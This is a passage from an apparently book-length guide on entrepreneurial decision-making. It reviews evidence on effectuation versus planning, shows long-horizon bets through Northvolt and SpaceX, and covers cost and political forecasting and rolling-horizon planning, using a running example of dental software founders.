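In 2009, Stuart Read, Michael Song and Willem Smit combined earlier studies covering 9,897 new ventures and found that effectuation was associated with better performance. Three of its practices, starting from available means, forming partnerships and making use of surprises, were each linked to better performance, but limiting losses to what the founder could afford had no clear link.

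But most of the earlier researchers hadn't set out to study effectuation, so Read and colleagues used measures that seemed close to its principles as stand-ins. For partnerships, these included the number of alliances a firm had, the number of outsiders on its board and its use of technology from elsewhere. Critics object that this relabels old measures. A causal founder can also form alliances, by listing the skills the plan requires and choosing partners who have them. The data on 9,897 ventures are good evidence that firms with more alliances did better, but much weaker evidence about whether their founders had reasoned effectually. Successful firms also find it easier to attract partners.

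A 2009 study of *business angels* (people who invest their own money in young firms) avoided part of this problem by looking at how investors made decisions. Those who relied more on control than on prediction had fewer failures and no fewer successes. This may not apply to founders, who have just one firm and can't choose among several as investors can.

### Founders who use both

Smolka, Verheul and colleagues measured both kinds of reasoning directly in *Get it together!*. They used 2011 survey answers from 1,453 university students in 25 countries who were already running a firm. Their average age was 31. Most of the firms were small, with median sales of about 12,500 euros a year, and almost half had no employees.

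The founders rated how much they had used each kind of reasoning when they set up the firm. They also rated its sales, market share and profit against competitors' on a scale from 1 to 7. The next table shows how strongly the two sets of ratings are linked. A figure of 0.23 means that founders who scored one standard deviation higher on a kind of reasoning rated their results 0.23 standard deviations higher, after allowing for things such as experience, hours worked and the size and age of the firm.

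| Kind of reasoning | Link with self-rated results |
| --- | --- |
| Causation | +0.23 |
| Effectuation, all parts together | +0.12 |
| Getting partners to commit early | +0.13 |
| Staying flexible | +0.10 |
| Experimenting | +0.03 (not clear) |
| Limiting losses to what is affordable | −0.06 |

The planning side had about twice as strong a link to results as the flexible side. Founders who scored high on both had an extra gain of 0.09, so the two seem to reinforce each other. Experimenting had no clear link to results on its own, but it went with better results among founders who also planned. This fits the evidence on testing with a theory, since founders who know their goal can choose better experiments.

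Smolka and colleagues also sorted about 2,000 founders by whether they relied more on causal or effectual reasoning. Most, 73.5 per cent, used the two about equally. The 19.7 per cent who were mainly effectual rated their results clearly lower than the balanced group did. The 6.8 per cent who were mainly causal rated theirs about the same as the balanced group did.

These results count against advice to give up planning, but they don't show that planning made the firms successful. The founders answered all the questions at one time and from memory. If a firm is doing well, its founder may remember a vague intention as a plan. Some people also give high ratings to everything, which would make their answers correlate. Smolka and colleagues checked for this and thought it a minor problem, though they couldn't rule it out.

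The finding on affordable losses may arise because the survey included only founders with a running firm. If the dental founders limit their loss to 30,000 euros and fail, they will still have 370,000 euros for another idea, but their closed firm won't appear in the survey. Founders who risked everything and failed won't appear either, while those who risked everything and succeeded will have larger firms. The survey therefore captures the growth that cautious founders give up but misses most of the benefit of having money left for another attempt. Smolka and colleagues similarly suggest that limiting losses helps founders fail cheaply and start again, but doesn't necessarily improve the present firm's performance.

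### When founders switch

A one-time survey can't show whether founders use both kinds of reasoning in the same decision or move from one to the other. In *Understanding dynamics of strategic decision-making in venture creation*, Reymen, Andries and colleagues followed 385 decisions in nine technology ventures. For each decision, they looked at whether the founders started from a goal or from their means, how the founders treated surprises and outsiders, and whether they aimed for the highest return or the smallest loss.

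The founders of the nine ventures mixed effectual and causal reasoning within important decisions, and their emphasis shifted back and forth rather than moving from effectual to causal as expected. When they perceived changes around them, such as more uncertainty, a shortage of money or pressure from investors and partners, they widened or narrowed the range of products, technologies and markets they were considering, which affected how they reasoned.

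The dental founders, for example, might plan their launch in detail for one clinic chain, lose the chain, and then look for any partner who will commit. Once they find a dental supplier to work with, they can plan again. A founder who believes that planning comes after effectuation might be slow to reconsider which approach to use when conditions change.

All nine ventures that Reymen and colleagues studied depended on technology, so the pattern may be different for a café or a web shop. They set out to explain how founders' reasoning changes over time, and nine ventures are too few to show which pattern leads to growth.

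### Whether effectuation is a theory that can fail

In 2015 Richard Arend, Hessam Sarooghi and Andrew Burkemper published a critique of effectuation, which they judged incomplete as a theory. This also matters in practice, because if researchers don't agree on what counts as effectual, a founder who succeeds can always look effectual afterwards. For example, signing a contract with a dental supplier could be described as an effectual commitment by a partner or as a causal step towards a sales target.

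Four groups replied in 2016. Read, Sarasvathy and two co-authors defended effectuation but accepted that researchers should explain in more detail how to combine it with prediction. Others argued for judging effectuation as an account of a process that unfolds over time, not as a set of fixed causes and effects.

The critics were right that effectuation needed clearer measures. The survey by Smolka and colleagues measured four parts of effectuation separately and found that the results were not all in the same direction, which is more useful to a founder than a single result for effectuation as a whole.

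The two sides disagree less about founders than you might expect from their labels. Sarasvathy wrote in 2001 that effectuation wasn't meant to be better or more efficient than causation, and in the 2024 restatement describes control without prediction as a complement to the predictive methods of science.

### A simulation of planners and flexible firms

Welter and Kim (2017), in *Effectuation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, used a computer model to compare effectual and causal firms under the same conditions. The effectual firms did better unless the causal firms could predict the future correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. This held in both of the settings they studied, which they called risky and uncertain.

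They used an *NK model*, which biologists first developed to study evolution. *N* is the number of yes-or-no choices that define a firm. The dental founders might have four: whether to charge monthly, send text reminders, include billing and sell through a supplier. This gives 16 possible versions of the firm, and the model assigns each one a payoff. *K* is the number of other choices that affect how well each choice works. If *K* is zero, a firm can improve one choice at a time and will end up with the best version. If *K* is high, a firm that does this can get stuck with a worse version, like the people in the lemonade experiment who worked on one part at a time.

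The simulation then runs in rounds:

1. Each firm starts with some version of the business.
2. The firms change their choices according to the rule they have been given. An effectual firm revises its position often. A causal firm aims for the version it predicts will be best and holds to that goal for longer.
3. In the risky setting, the payoffs stay the same. In the uncertain setting, they suddenly change, so that a version that earned a lot may now earn little.
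4. The researchers vary how often the causal firms' predictions are right, and compare the two groups' payoffs.

Arend (2022), in *Balancing the perceptions of NK modelling with critical insights*, examined the model and agreed that one result was clear. When payoffs keep changing, a firm that keeps each decision for a short time does better than one that keeps it for a long time, unless the slower firm can predict very accurately where the best positions will be. Arend is one of the three critics from 2015, which makes this agreement more credible. But the result concerns how quickly firms revise decisions, and effectuation includes much more than that.

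### Where the 75 per cent comes from

A simpler example, with figures invented to give the same answer as Welter and Kim's, shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose the dental founders predict which version of the software clinics will want next year, then spend the year building it. They earn 10,000 euros a month if they are right and 4,000 if they are wrong. Founders who predict nothing and improve the software in small steps earn 8,500 a month, whichever version clinics want.

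If the planners are right with probability *q*, they earn 10,000*q* + 4,000(1 − *q*) on average. Planning is therefore better when

*q* > (small steps − wrong plan) / (right plan − wrong plan)

In the example this is 4,500 / 6,000, or 75 per cent. The next table changes the three payoffs.

| Change to the example | Right plan, euros a month | Wrong plan | Small steps | Planners must be right more than |
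| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 4,000 | 8,500 | 75% |
| Frequent changes are costly | 10,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 50% |
| Knowing the goal makes work more efficient | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,500 | 56% |
| Planners drop a wrong plan halfway | 10,000 | 6,000 | 8,500 | 63% |
| All three of these | 12,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 17% |
| The market moves before the plan is finished | 9,000 | 4,000 | 8,500 | 90% |

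Each change is reasonable for some real venture, and together they move the threshold from 17 to 90 per cent.

Arend argues that Welter and Kim's model leaves out several of these effects. It has no costs of flexibility, such as retraining staff or having too little capacity when orders arrive, and no benefits of planning, such as doing later work more accurately and efficiently. Both omissions favour the flexible firms, so a model that included them would probably give a threshold below 75 per cent. In the table, costly changes lower it to 50 per cent and more efficient work lowers it to 56 per cent.

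Other omissions make it hard to say what the model is about. It leaves out affordable loss, one of the main parts of effectuation, and Arend concludes that it doesn't really test the theory. Its two settings also don't match the usual meanings of risk and Knightian uncertainty. Risk usually means known outcomes with known probabilities, which doesn't describe a market whose payoffs never change. Under Knightian uncertainty the odds are unknown, but a computer that draws new payoffs at random from a fixed range is still following known odds.

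How hard it is to be correct 75 per cent of the time depends on the number of options. Founders choosing between two versions of a product would be right half the time by guessing, so 75 per cent is a modest achievement. With 16 versions, a guess would be right about 6 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent would be extraordinary. The threshold also cannot be compared with the accuracy of owners' revenue forecasts, because a forecast can miss by 30 per cent and still point to the right decision, as the dental founders' cash forecast did.

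Welter and Kim's more general conclusion is easier to defend. They suggest that effectuation is useful wherever prediction is difficult, not only under Knightian uncertainty. This fits the evidence that owners forecast badly even with years of sales records. But founders shouldn't choose a method by estimating how often their predictions are right and comparing that estimate with 75 percent.

### Simulations in which partners help to build the product

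*Simulating the clash of effectual and causal processes* (Schlueter and Brettel, 2011), an earlier model with similar results, simulated firms that earn more the better their products fit what customers want. Effectual firms could outperform causal ones under ordinary risk, even without commitments from partners. The result also depended on how concentrated or fragmented the target market was. Founders selling to a few similar customers may therefore need different methods from founders selling to many small groups, even if their markets are equally hard to predict.

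The two researchers later worked with René Mauer and Robert Wuebker on a more detailed version, *Prediction and control* (2018), which simulated a world of firms and consumers. The causal firms started with an idea, collected information from consumers and adjusted the idea to suit them. The effectual firms instead persuaded other firms to commit resources and built the product with them.

Mauer and colleagues also split uncertainty into three parts and varied them: how unpredictable the environment was, how unclear the firms' own goals were, and *isotropy*, which means that a firm can't tell in advance which information matters. The dental founders face all three if they don't know what dentists will want next year, whether to aim for a small steady firm or a large one, or whether to study dentists, patients or insurers.

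They found that the link between the environment and the best way to search was more complicated than earlier work had suggested. They advise founders to choose a way of searching that suits both the idea and its circumstances. This is more believable than a threshold, because the three kinds of uncertainty needn't have the same effect. Founders who can't tell which information matters may waste months on market research, while those who know what to ask but lack the answers could get them from a few interviews.

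The simulations also define a causal firm differently. In Welter and Kim's model, it predicts the best position and holds to it. In the model by Mauer and colleagues, it asks consumers what they want and changes the product, much as the lean startup method recommends. The dental founders who interview twenty clinics and then redesign their booking page would be causal in the second model, but they revise their decisions quickly, like the effectual firms in the first. A result favoring effectuation in either model is therefore not a reason for them to stop interviewing clinics.

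## When a venture has to bet on the distant future

Founders who sell software to dental clinics can interview the clinics and change their product within weeks. A venture that builds battery factories or rockets has to spend large sums years before its customers can respond, and even a software venture can lose its advantage by testing in public. These founders have to bet on something they can't yet check. Long-range forecasts can help them a little, because forecasters have predicted the costs of established technologies and some slow political changes fairly well ten or twenty years ahead. It is much harder to predict which firm will profit from a trend.

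### Why some ventures can't wait for feedback

Feedback helps only if it arrives before the next big decision. Founders with a ten-day feedback cycle can correct themselves 36 times a year. Founders whose product takes five years to build can do so only twice in a decade, and they have to forecast demand five years ahead to decide how much to build.

Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England, shows the effect of a long lead time, although an established company rather than a new venture is building it. About ten years before the planned opening in 2023, the builders and the government agreed a price for its electricity of about 14 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Solar plants in Germany were producing at 9 to 16 cents in 2013, and a year later a solar developer in Dubai won a contract at 6 cents. The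 prices aren't fully comparable because solar power is only available by day. But solar modules were getting about 10 per cent cheaper every year, and the station still hadn't opened in 2026.

Some ventures can't divide their investment into small steps. Iridium, a satellite phone company, needed 66 satellites because each one passes over a caller within minutes. With a tenth of the fleet, customers would have had no signal most of the time. The company spent about $5 billion before it opened for business in November 1998. It filed for bankruptcy nine months later, after ordinary mobile networks had spread to many of the places where it had expected travellers to need its phones.

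Factories have a milder version of the same problem. Engineers often assume that a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much to build, which makes its building cost per unit of output about 2.5 times as high. A small plant can therefore show whether the process works, but if it loses money, that doesn't show whether a large plant would too.

In some markets, early scale decides who wins. An auction site, for example, attracts buyers by having many sellers, and sellers by having many buyers. Yahoo opened an auction site in Japan in September 1999, about five months before eBay, and eBay left the country in 2002. The head start was only one of Yahoo's advantages, since eBay charged fees and Yahoo at first did not. But founders who wait for evidence in such a market may find that a rival already has the customers.

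Founders can easily overestimate this danger. Gans and Stern (2017), in *Multiple paths to value*, describe two American ventures that sold groceries online in the late 1990s. Webvan built its own stores and delivery system at great expense, while Peapod sold on behalf of existing grocers. Webvan collapsed and Peapod survived. Online shoppers could easily switch grocers, so Webvan's early size did little to keep its customers.

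Fast feedback can also be too dangerous. The management scholar David Clough warns that releasing rough versions of complex hardware such as medical devices can be harmful, citing the blood-testing company Theranos. A faulty blood test can lead to the wrong treatment, which is more serious than the missed appointment that results if the dental founders' booking page fails.

### When a public test helps a rival

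A venture that shows an unfinished product to customers also shows it to competitors. Contigiani (2023), in *Experimentation and appropriability in early-stage ventures*, studied how 1,203 American software ventures responded to this risk. (*Appropriability* is a firm's ability to keep the value of its own innovation.) The US Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* made patents harder to get for some kinds of software, mainly business and financial, but not for others. Contigiani identified which ventures tested in public before a full launch by the terms software firms use for their releases, such as "beta" for a trial version.

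After the ruling, the affected ventures became less likely to test in public. The drop was larger among ventures with strong competition, which had more rivals to copy them, and among those with little uncertainty, which had less to learn from testing. Ventures didn't choose when the court would rule, so this is better evidence than a comparison between founders who test and founders who don't. It shows that founders thought the risk of copying had risen, but not how often rivals copied anyone.

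In *The Downside of Applying Lean Startup Principles*, a Knowledge@Wharton interview about an earlier version of the study, Contigiani adds that the affected ventures launched their full products sooner. Changing a product after launch costs more, but a launched product starts to build a brand and a customer base, which are harder to copy than a feature. Affected ventures that kept testing a lot were less likely to raise money or find a buyer. This result is only a correlation, and ventures with weak products may have needed more tests.

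*Alice* changed the downside of testing, but the benefit of testing varies too. *Experimentation In Early-Stage Ventures*, the dissertation behind the study, includes a model in which a public test is worth running only if the market is uncertain enough and the test accurate enough. The dental founders' test would be worth nothing if they lost a third of the prize, whether to a copycat or to delay.

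Founders can often learn what they need without revealing much. The dental founders could ask clinics how many appointments patients miss, or show the software to five clinics that agree to keep it confidential. But private demonstrations can also be risky. Robert Kearns, who invented an intermittent windscreen wiper, hoped to make a deal with Ford. According to Smith School of Business' *Solving the entrepreneurial paradox*, Ford chose to make the wipers itself once it had access to the technology.

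### When testing one strategy rules out another

Gans, Stern and Wu (2019) argue in *Foundations of entrepreneurial strategy* that testing a strategy can also limit a venture's later choices. An idea usually has several workable strategies, and a venture can't pursue them all. Founders can rule out the bad ones by analysis, but the rest will look about equally good. To rank those, founders have to try them, and trying one requires some commitment that may close off the others. Clough quotes the resulting paradox, that experimentation "ultimately results in some level of commitment".

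PillPack, an online pharmacy, could have worked with established chains such as CVS and Walgreens or competed with them. According to MIT Sloan, the company chose to compete, which ended any prospect of partnering with the chains but made it attractive to Amazon, a newcomer to the market. Amazon bought PillPack in 2018 for about $1 billion.

The dental founders face a similar choice between selling directly to clinics and selling through the dental supplier. If they test direct sales, the supplier may see them as a rival and refuse to work with them. The test was worth 52,000 euros if it had no other cost. If testing would also lose them a partnership worth 60,000 euros on average, they should skip the test and take the partnership.

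Gans and Stern advise founders not to commit until two equally attractive strategies remain, then to choose one. Their argument rests on a theoretical model and selected cases, so it doesn't show how often tests close off other strategies. Many tests leave them all open. For example, the founders can ask ten dentists what they pay for software without offending anyone, so they can start there and leave direct sales until later.

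*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020), another theoretical paper, suggests that exploring a technology in stages can stall innovation because profits from one stage reduce the gain from moving to the next. This is called the *replacement effect*. Suppose the dental founders earn 10,000 euros a month from a simple version and could earn 14,000 from a much better one. The better version would add only 4,000 for them, but 14,000 for a rival starting from nothing. Founders who committed to the better technology from the start wouldn't have this reason to hold back.

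### Forecasting what a technology will cost

Founders who have to commit early can at least look for things that are predictable. Farmer and Lafond tested whether the falling cost of technologies is predictable. They collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to milk and beer, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen.

For the other 53, they went back to each past year, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and assumed it would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened. They used little data for each forecast so that they could make many.

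They expected the squared error to grow in proportion to

*h* + *h*² / *m*

where *h* is the forecast horizon in years and *m* is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. This is the formula behind the dental venture's sales errors, with one part for shocks and one for a misjudged trend. With five years of data, it implies that the typical error is about five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large 20 years ahead.

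The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Forecasts based on more years of data were more accurate. More than about 11 years ahead, progress seemed to be slower than forecast.

The next table applies the adjusted formula to five of the technologies, using all the data available for each. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by the factor in the last column gives a 95 per cent range.

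| Technology | Years of data | Change in cost a year | Central forecast after ten years | Factor for the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk, United States | 79 | −2% | 18% cheaper | 1.2 |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 20 | −4% | 33% cheaper | 1.7 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 63% cheaper | 4.2 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 99% cheaper | 9.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | Over 99.9% cheaper | More than 10,000 |

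Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, but a founder doesn't always need a precise forecast. Even at the expensive end of the forecast range, a transistor would cost about a sixteenth as much after ten years, so a venture that needed much cheaper transistors could safely plan on them. But a venture that needed solar modules to halve in price would be taking a real risk.

Farmer and Lafond started from the 2013 solar module price of 82 US cents per watt. Their method gives a central forecast of about 27 cents for 2024, with a range from 6 cents to $1.24. By late 2024, modules were selling for around 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money. The price dropped, as forecast, and ended just inside the range, but a factory built to compete at 27 cents would have been in serious trouble.

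The 13 technologies dropped from the analysis include crude oil, petrol and American maize, whose costs showed no clear downward trend. The cost of nuclear electricity rose. For decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were consistently too low by a factor of about three, which suggests that a simple trend is a useful check on forecasts by people with a stake in the answer.

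The study probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, but a forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which ones would keep improving. Cost records are also more likely to exist for technologies that people kept making. Using a different trend wouldn't have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

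### Forecasting slow political change

A venture that builds a factory depends on borders, trade and wars for decades, so political forecasts matter to it, even if they seem a less promising guide. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the probabilities that 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave for which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these questions because such changes are rare but not unheard of.

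The researchers scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. They compared the forecasters with a rule that gave every country the base rate for that period.

| Question | Years ahead | Base rate | Score of the base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
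| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the base rate for the next 25 years, which nobody could have known in 1997. Experts on nuclear weapons still beat it easily at the longer horizons. Their 25-year forecasts gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, experts were no better than anyone else, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast.

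The nuclear experts probably did well because they understood what keeps countries from building a bomb. One argued in 1997 that many countries could build one but that strong pressures deterred them, except in South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, the experts' lead over the non-experts grew as forecasts looked further ahead.

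But only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and the study had four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues say they picked questions that gave forecasters a fair chance, in a calm period of history. They also calculated that if someone had used a nuclear weapon in war before 2022, the experts would have scored worse, because they had thought this less likely than the others did.

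The forecasters also didn't raise their probabilities enough as the horizon grew, a mistake founders can easily avoid. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, its chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a large company will give away similar dental software, the chance is 41 per cent over five years and 65 per cent over ten. A founder who considers only the annual figure will underestimate the risk to a five-year plan.

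### Why a correct trend doesn't pick the winner

Forecasts of slow trends are more reliable than forecasts of one firm's sales, partly because many separate shocks cancel out. If one dental clinic closes, the country's spending on dentistry hardly changes. Some trends are also easier to forecast because most of their causes already exist. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. It was only about 4 per cent too high, and more than half of the people alive in 2000 had been born before the forecast was made. Base rates are reliable for a similar reason, since they average over many cases, but they predict how many ventures will fail, not which ones.

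A firm's sales depend on the size of the market and on the firm's share of it. Suppose the dental founders can forecast the market for dental software in five years to within a factor of 1.5, but their own share only to within a factor of 10. If the two errors are independent, they can forecast their sales to within a factor of about 10.4. Even with a perfect forecast of the market, the factor would still be 10, so more market research would barely improve their sales forecast.

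Rivals can see the trend too. If ten firms correctly forecast demand in a market, and each builds enough to supply a fifth of it, together they will have twice the capacity needed. Prices will then fall, and customers will get most of the benefit. People who expected solar power to boom were right, but Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012.

### Northvolt

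Peter Carlsson and Paolo Cerruti, who had both worked at Tesla, founded Northvolt in 2016 to make batteries in Sweden for European carmakers. They correctly expected sales of electric cars to grow quickly. According to the International Energy Agency, worldwide sales, including plug-in hybrids, rose from under a million in 2016 to about 17 million in 2024.

A battery plant takes years to build and needs large volumes to compete on cost, so Northvolt couldn't wait for demand to appear before building one. It ran a pilot line before it opened its main plant in Skellefteå, which produced its first battery cell at the end of 2021. But Northvolt still struggled to make good cells there in quantity. In 2023 the plant produced less than 1 per cent of its first stage's designed capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year.

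Waste and low output can ruin a battery maker however many customers it has. If a plant scraps four cells in ten, it buys materials for ten cells to sell six, so the materials in each good cell cost 67 per cent more. Northvolt had also announced further plants in Germany and Canada before the first one worked, while trying to make its own cathode material, an expensive part of a battery. The American company Lyten, which took over the Skellefteå plant, imports that material from Asia and is looking for a partner to make it on site, according to Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026).

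In June 2024 BMW cancelled a 2 billion euro order with Northvolt. Sales of fully electric cars in the European Union fell by about 6 per cent that year, so the long-run forecast, though right about the decade, was wrong for the year when Northvolt was running out of money. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the largest in Sweden in modern times according to Realtid's *Tidigare anställda köper Northvolt-teknik* (2026). In its announcement, the company blamed expensive capital, supply problems and changes in demand, as well as its own difficulties in increasing production.

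The creditors couldn't recover much from such specialised assets. The German state bank KfW had put about 600 million euros into the project, and Lyten reportedly agreed to pay about 60 million for the German site (*Lyten übernimmt Northvolt-Gelände wohl für 60 Millionen Euro*, 2026).

Northvolt had to bet early on demand, but it could have tested its ability to manufacture for longer before committing to more plants. Waiting would have risked losing customers and subsidies to faster rivals, and nobody knows whether the slower plan would have worked. The company's own mistakes may explain only part of its failure. The Norwegian battery maker Morrow went bankrupt in May 2026 (Evertiq, *Lyten selected as preferred bidder for Morrow Batteries*, 2026), and *US firm Lyten sets sights on Norway's Morrow Batteries following Northvolt acquisition* (Murray, 2026) describes both companies as part of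 a group of failed European battery startups. These startups all had to compete with Asian firms that had years more experience.

### SpaceX

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 with the distant aim of settling Mars. The company started with a small rocket, Falcon 1, whose first three launches failed in March 2006, March 2007 and August 2008. On the third flight, leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. The engineers lengthened the wait before separation, and eight weeks later the fourth flight reached orbit. Musk has said the company had no money for a fifth attempt.

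In December 2008, NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX used this work to develop Falcon 9, a larger rocket than its Falcon 1. NASA reported in 2011 that SpaceX had spent about $390 million developing both rockets. Using its own cost model, NASA would have predicted a cost of between about $1.7 billion and $4 billion for Falcon 9 alone.

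SpaceX also found a cheap way to test the landings it needed for reusable rockets. After launching satellites that customers had already paid to send up, it tried to land the rocket's first stage, which other companies threw away after each flight. A crash therefore cost little beyond a rocket that SpaceX would have lost anyway. After several failures, it landed a first stage in December 2015, and it flew a used one in March 2017. The dental founders could similarly try out a new feature on clinics that already pay for the basic software.

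Musk's dated forecasts were much less successful. In 2017 he presented a plan to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, and neither happened. The goal of reaching Mars still helped SpaceX choose what to test. Travel to Mars would be far too expensive with rockets that fly once, so even without knowing when it would get there, SpaceX could see that it should learn to land a rocket. It could also earn money from each step, so its survival didn't depend on the Mars forecast.

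### Other ventures that made similar bets

SpaceX might easily have failed with its method of launching small rockets often and fixing them after each failure. If each Falcon 1 launch had a one-in-four chance of success, nearly a third of companies that did the same things would have failed four times in a row and run out of money. Astra, another American company that used this method, reached orbit twice with a small rocket that it gave up on in 2022.

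Building ahead of demand has also succeeded. CATL, a Chinese company founded in 2011, invested heavily in battery plants and became the world's largest maker of batteries for electric cars within about six years. It had strong government support and a protected home market, so its success doesn't prove that Northvolt's plan was sound.

Northvolt is famous for failing and SpaceX for succeeding, but they differ in far more than how they made decisions. SpaceX had a government customer that would pay for a few launches a year, while Northvolt's carmaker customers needed millions of nearly identical cells at a price Asian factories had already set. A rocket company can learn a lot from one explosion, but a battery company has to trace a small share of faulty cells to a cause that may lie in any of dozens of production steps. Measuring how much rapid testing or early commitment contributed would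 require records of every venture that made comparable bets.

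## Planning in short, revised steps

Founders can pursue a long-term goal without relying on a long-range forecast. With a *rolling plan*, they plan some way ahead, carry out only the first step, measure the result and then revise the plan. The less they know, the less far ahead they should usually plan, and they can extend the plan as their records build up. Mathematical results strongly support this approach in simple problems, but the evidence from real ventures is much thinner and comes mainly from small case studies.

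### How far ahead to look

Suppose the dental founders make a six-month plan at the start of March. They work out the details only for March, when they will phone 200 clinics, and sketch April to August. At the end of March they count the sign-ups, revise the remaining months and add September.

The founders plan six months ahead, their *planning horizon*, but commit only to the first month, their *decision horizon*. According to *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, a planning horizon is long enough if nothing after it could change the best decision now. The records company takes four months to approve a connection to the dental software, so founders who planned only two months ahead would apply too late. Six months is enough if nothing else they must start in March takes longer than the approval.

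*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a similar idea, the horizon beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. But this horizon assumes the information is correct, and the study treats the best horizon under uncertainty as a separate question. When forecasts are poor, looking further ahead can do harm.

### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

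Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* using *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step, the planner picks an action, receives a payoff and moves to another situation with a certain probability. The planner doesn't know these probabilities, so it estimates them from past experience and chooses the plan that would be best if the estimates were exactly right.

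Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse this plan can be than the best possible one. Rewritten in steps ahead instead of the discount factors they use, the loss is very probably no more than

*R* × [(*T* − *H*) + 2*H*² × √(*L* / 2*n*)]

where *R* is the largest payoff in one step, *T* is the number of steps that matter, and *H* is the number the planner looks ahead. The planner has seen each action tried *n* times in each situation, and *L* depends on how many different plans could look best.

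The *T* − *H* part is the loss from ignoring later payoffs, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The rest is the loss from wrong estimates, which grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. If *L* were constant, the limit would be lowest at *H* = ¼√(2*n* / *L*), so four times as much data would double the best horizon. Because *L* rises with *H*, the best horizon should lengthen more slowly than that. The formula gives a worst case, so founders can't use it to choose a number of months, but it shows whether a change in each quantity favors a longer or shorter horizon.

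Long plans fail here because they overfit the data, as complicated statistical models do. With ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible plans. Only one of them can come out best for a planner that looks only at the immediate payoff, but at least 256 could for a planner that looks far enough ahead, depending on the estimates. With that many candidates, the winning plan is more likely to have come out best by chance.

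Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. The payoffs mattered over about 100 steps, and the planner learned from between 5 and 50 histories of ten steps each. The best horizon grew with the data in almost every problem, but even with 50 histories it averaged less than three steps. In another test, the planner had an accurate model but only enough time to try a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate horizon was again best, and it lengthened as that number rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

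*HaM-World* (2026), an AI system that learns to control simulated machines, plans again after every step. Looking 6 to 14 steps ahead worked best on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of them were 9 to 86 per cent worse than at the usual six, and planning took three to five times as long. Because the system corrected its plan using a real observation at each step, it did not need an accurate 20-step forecast.

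These planners face the same situations repeatedly, while founders face many of theirs only once. Founders with lead times as long as Northvolt's also can't shorten their planning horizon just because their forecasts are poor.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a practical way to choose the planning horizon. They set aside part of the data, made plans with different horizons from the rest, and used the horizon that did best on the data they had set aside. This did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon, whether data were scarce or plentiful. Founders can do a rougher version by comparing their old forecasts with what happened. If their one-month sales forecasts have usually been within a fifth of actual sales and their six-month forecasts have been useless, they can use the one-month forecasts to schedule staff but shouldn't sign a lease based on the six-month ones.

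### Paying in advance for a longer plan

Writing down a later step costs almost nothing, but keeping it available can be expensive, because founders may have to reserve a factory, hire a team or apply for a permit. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) models how many such steps a firm should pay for at the start.

In their main example, a company explores for oil in up to three stages. Each stage costs 10 to carry out and has an even chance of finding oil worth 100. The company must also pay for access, which costs 10 for one stage, 25 for two and 45 for three if it buys them at the start. It can add stages later. Starting with one stage and adding another after each failure is worth 52.5 on average, compared with 42.5 for buying two at the start and 25 for buying three. The company uses 1.75 stages on average.

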